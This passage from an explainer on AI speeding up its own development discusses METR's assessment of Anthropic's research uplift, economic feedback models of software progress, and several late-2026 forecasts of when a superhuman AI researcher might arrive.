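Whether Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold depends heavily on the baseline. The policy compares current progress with the fastest rate sustained in the past, while METR compares it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. If the company had once sustained 17 points a year on its index, a current rate of 29 would be only 1.7 times as fast. But Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's code in 2025, so part of METR's baseline may include help from AI. Removing that help would lower the baseline and increase the estimated acceleration.

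The August claim and the policy also seem to use different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, whereas the policy compares current progress with past progress. If progress were twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore make progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic could then meet the policy's first condition while truthfully reporting that AI had not doubled the speed of its research.

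The dispute over R&D compute bears on the second condition. If Tadepalli is right, AI directly caused less than half of the acceleration, and Anthropic could argue that faster growth in compute caused much of the rest. The word "plausibly" makes that argument difficult, especially if Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. But the policy, as Cotra summarizes it, does not specify how to count compute that a company buys for that reason.

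## Models of AI speeding up its own development

If AI has helped Anthropic double its pace, progress could settle at the new speed, or every improvement in AI could bring the next one sooner. This feedback could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Economists and forecasters study the feedback with models in which better software adds to the research workforce, which then improves the software further.

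### The feedback equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe software progress with the equation behind Whitfill and colleagues' model of the time horizon, but with labor in place of experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × L^λ

A is software efficiency, which rises when better methods let developers train or run equally good AI with less compute. L is research labor by people or AI. λ is now how much a larger workforce helps, and β is again how much harder improvements become to find.

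The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

Suppose AI does all the research and a company's stock of chips stays fixed. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling also takes more work, and r determines how much more:

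- If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work. A workforce twice as large needs only 0.7 times as long, so progress speeds up.
- If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work, and the pace stays the same.
- If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work and twice as long, so progress fades.

The differences build up quickly. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that better software currently doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation takes that long and λ is 1, the next ones go as follows:

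| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All five (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 months | 1.1 months | 13 months |
| 1.4 | 3.7 months | 2.0 months | 16 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 23 months |
| 0.7 | 6.1 months | 15 months | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | 9 months | 6 years | 12 years |

The top row soon reaches a practical limit because training a leading model can take three months or more. A company could use a doubling every month only if it could keep improving existing models without training new ones from scratch.

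The table also leaves out the jump in labor when full automation arrives. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On METR's RE-Bench tasks, models generated about 5 × 10^5 tokens in attempts of up to eight hours. If AI as good as an expert used tokens at the same rate, OpenAI could run

10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

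### Estimates of r

The main estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Its central values for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above one. But the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these include values below one, so in those areas the data are also compatible with progress that fades.

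*GATE* (2025), which presents a model of AI automation and the economy, reports that an earlier study by Ege Erdil and colleagues found returns of about 1.25 for several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess programs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers that study's evidence inconclusive but strong enough that developers should prepare for accelerating software progress.

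Even a reliable estimate of r would not determine how fast progress would accelerate, because that depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. AI would then progress as much in about five weeks as it would in a year at today's pace.

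A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast. That is optimistic, since researchers often duplicate each other's work, and many models limit λ to 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months. *GATE* combines its r of 1.25 with a λ of only 0.4. With those values, each doubling would take 95% as long as the last, and progress would take more than six years to become ten times as fast. By then, software would be about three trillion times as efficient, so it would probably reach some physical limit first.

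The data behind r have other weaknesses, several of which Chan and colleagues describe. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run models, but existing estimates of r are based on how efficiently developers can train them. Compute also grew rapidly during the period the data cover. If some methods work well only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then some gains counted as research progress also required more chips, and r would be lower if the stock of chips were fixed.

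Ho and Whitfill measure labor by counting the people who published papers in a field. If useful ideas came from a neighboring field that grew at a different rate, the estimate could be too high or too low. The estimates also mostly ignore improvements made after pre-training, which would make r too low. Economists have tested the equation on fields that improved by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds when efficiency doubles every few months. Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would help more than further analysis of the same historical data.

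*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that a single r hides the difference between software efficiency and capability. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, while more capable software reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. If the tasks depend on each other, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would have to wait for people to finish their part. In the paper's model, an explosion therefore requires returns above one for both efficiency and capability.

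### When experiments run short

The equation for r includes only labor as an input to research, but researchers also need compute for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a company with many researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

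A simple case shows what is at stake. If labor and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed, total research effort grows as follows:

| σ | With 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

A σ of 0.5 gives more than half as much research as a σ of 1 when labor grows tenfold, but only about a sixteenth as much when it grows a thousandfold. Moderate gains in labor are therefore weak evidence of what would happen once AI replaced the entire workforce.

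Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, as in Greenblatt's formula, r multiplied by labor's exponent has to exceed 1. With his exponent of 0.55, r would have to be above 1.8, which is near the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires new improvements to get easier to find as software advances. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

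The study estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. In its basic model, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per researcher. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

Their other model counts experiments instead of FLOP. It assumes that researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, so each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. Better methods don't change this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional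 researchers contribute nothing without additional experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 yearly observations of companies, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. That assumption especially weakens the estimate of −0.10, because it means the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in the data. Accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate of 2.58, which should not have happened if the basic model were correct.

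The scale at which researchers need to test ideas may matter more than either number. If tests at a thousandth of full scale were enough, a company could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. That would be a one-time gain, though, and research could still run short of compute later unless AI kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

### How strong the loop is now

The July 2026 work by Cunningham and colleagues, whose authors include Whitfill, avoids having to specify exactly how labor and compute combine. It asks whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any growth in human labor or compute, which the economists call self-sustaining acceleration. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds one:

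- The return to research. Methods and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
- The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- The number of ECI points gained when methods become about 2.7 times as efficient, which they estimate at 6.5.

The second quantity is the unknown one. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must increase research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, and the company's models had gained roughly 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit from AI was close to zero. Each point therefore added about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which was too little for the loop to sustain itself. The fourfold gain was probably an overestimate, so the increase per point was probably even smaller.

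METR's later findings do not clearly change this result. Suppose Anthropic's labor uplift rose in one year from none to a factor of nine, the figure implied by Cotra's assumptions, while the company's index rose 29 points. Each point would have increased labor by about 8% on average, and total research effort by less. But the most recent points could have added much more. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as AI improves, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

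The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. Their figure of 6.5 points comes from comparing many models whose methods improved as their compute grew. The LLaMA models, which shared methods within each generation, gained only about 4 points for the same increase in compute. Using that figure instead would raise the threshold to 25%. Cunningham and colleagues describe the calibration as very loose and intended as a first draft.

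Even a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself for a while might produce only a temporary acceleration. Suppose that two parts of training each account for half of the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that part costs almost nothing, training is about twice as efficient, and further work on that part achieves little. AI might also become much better at writing software and improving training methods but not at messier work, in which case AI research would accelerate much more than the rest of the economy.

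Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. The condition above leaves this out, though Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening. Progress could therefore keep accelerating even if the software loop were too weak to sustain the acceleration alone, but only as fast as companies could build data centers.

### Two models that produce dates

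The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones using a feedback model called the AI Futures Model. In this model, AI first automates coding and then research taste, the judgment needed to choose good experiments. The first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The forecasters choose the METR time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then estimate how much more effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. The model then projects when training compute and better methods will supply that amount.

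In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo reduced the required time horizon at 80% success from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Extrapolating the time horizon trend alone would give a later date. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours at its release in February 2026. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take 10.7 more doublings, which at four months each would last until September 2029. The model can give an earlier date because, in it, later doublings can take less effective compute than earlier ones and AI can speed up research along the way.

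By August, the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, instead of the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They subtract one from the uplift, because an uplift of one means no help from AI, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, an uplift of 3 leaves a remainder of 2, and if that doubled every six months, uplift would reach 33 in two years. This method measures usefulness more directly, but it depends on knowing the current uplift, and estimates of that vary widely.

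In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simpler version of the AI Futures Model in METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates. It has only eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI R&D in about 2032. In this version, the automated share of research depends directly on effective compute, so Kwa did not need to specify which time horizon counts as automation. If AI did 99% of the work and people concentrated on the rest, the same amount of human labor could accomplish up to 100 times as much.

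Kwa's 2032 date is for 99% automation of AI R&D, while Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date is for an Automated Coder. An Automated Coder could leave people to choose the experiments and interpret the results, but 99% automation would have to include most of that work.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic contradicted the AI Futures Model within three months of the August update. METR's estimates implied that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

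The new forecasts are about a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather rely entirely on AI than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. On November 10, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expected it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

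They compared several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's result | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in R&D uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how automated its tasks are | Late 2027 |
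| Davidson's simple model of an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from running the existing model with many combinations of assumptions and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In a typical one of these runs, AI already has the research taste of a median researcher by September, and further automation then accelerates progress. The date is later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, because in most of them the speedup had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months.

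This method may be the least trustworthy of the six, because it relies on a model that had just made a large error. If the model had the wrong structure, the few runs that match METR's result may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the error but reached no strong conclusion.

Extrapolating the trend in research taste, assuming that AI will not speed up research any further, gives a date about half a year later, partly because the trend starts from a lower level. The estimates based on ECI depend on when the uplift began. If AI had hardly helped a year earlier, the uplift rose steeply within that year, and extending that rise gives July. If the staff's reports are right, part of the uplift came earlier, so the rise was slower and the date is December.

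Extending Anthropic's task data also leaves out feedback. The estimate from labor uplift assumes steady exponential growth. Lifland and colleagues think this growth rate may be too slow, but also that staff may have exaggerated the uplift. Davidson's model is meant for a different question, because it assumes that an explosion happens.

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. METR would not have been surprised if progress had sped up only 1.3-fold. In that case, if AI still caused 80% of the increase, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic was at about that level in the spring of 2026. With Kokotajlo's median assumptions, the AI Futures Model put takeoff about two years after that level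 is reached, so the low end of METR's range would suggest takeoff around late 2028.

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier after METR's assessment. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

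### Faster automation without an explosion

AI could take over AI research soon without progress then accelerating out of control. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these as separate questions and concludes that METR's assessment is much stronger evidence for early automation than for an explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

| Stage | Davidson's conclusion |
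|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labor | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labor increases total research effort | Stronger than he thought, but compute could still limit it |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | A little stronger than he thought |

Early automation depends mainly on the first stage. A moderate rise in capability seems to have greatly increased useful labor, so AI is closer to doing all the research than Davidson had believed, and is getting closer more quickly than he had believed.

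An explosion requires all three stages to remain strong while compute stays fixed. Davidson argues that the recent speedup rules out the most pessimistic views of the second stage, since extra labor made progress about twice as fast without faster growth in compute. The table of σ values supports his argument, because with a σ of 0.5 extra labor can at most double research effort, but under Cotra's assumptions methods had to improve three times as fast. This reasoning fails if Anthropic also increased its R&D compute faster than before. Even if Davidson is right about the past year, a shortage of experiments could appear later, when AI labor has grown much more.

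The third stage looks stronger because some recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which made AI easier to improve. Davidson changed his view of this stage only slightly because he attributes most of the acceleration to AI labor. People who doubt that AI labor was the cause should change their view more, since the faster progress would then need another explanation.

Davidson thinks the case for an explosion is far from overwhelming and that one might or might not happen. He is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is, although the project includes his model in its list of methods. He also estimates that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if progress did not keep accelerating, and he does not think society could handle that pace.

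Karthik Tadepalli, who is not part of the AI Futures Project, goes further. He largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people changed their forecasts too quickly. He still thinks R&D compute explains much of the acceleration. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling R&D compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any additional help from AI.

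He also finds the reported labor uplift hard to believe. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, to losing its best AI. The share of researchers is so high because he assumes it takes about 50 people to match one person working seven times as fast. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up much less to keep their AI, which by the same reasoning implies an uplift of about 1.3 and overall progress only 10 to 12% faster.

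OpenAI's question compared the best AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so it does not settle how large the uplift is at Anthropic. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3 but not close to 7.

Google's recent progress also makes him doubt that AI labor decides which company leads. He had expected Anthropic and OpenAI to stay ahead because they had better models for their own research, but Google's Gemini 4 models have caught up on many public benchmarks. He grants that Google is probably still behind in the models it uses internally.

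His objection to the final step of the forecast does not depend on the size of the uplift. In the AI Futures Model, getting from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in almost every field takes more of the same kind of research. People who expect a longer delay often argue that such AI would need data from other fields, which could be slow to collect however good the AI researcher is. METR studied only research at an AI company, so someone with that view could accept its assessment and still not expect superintelligence in 2027.
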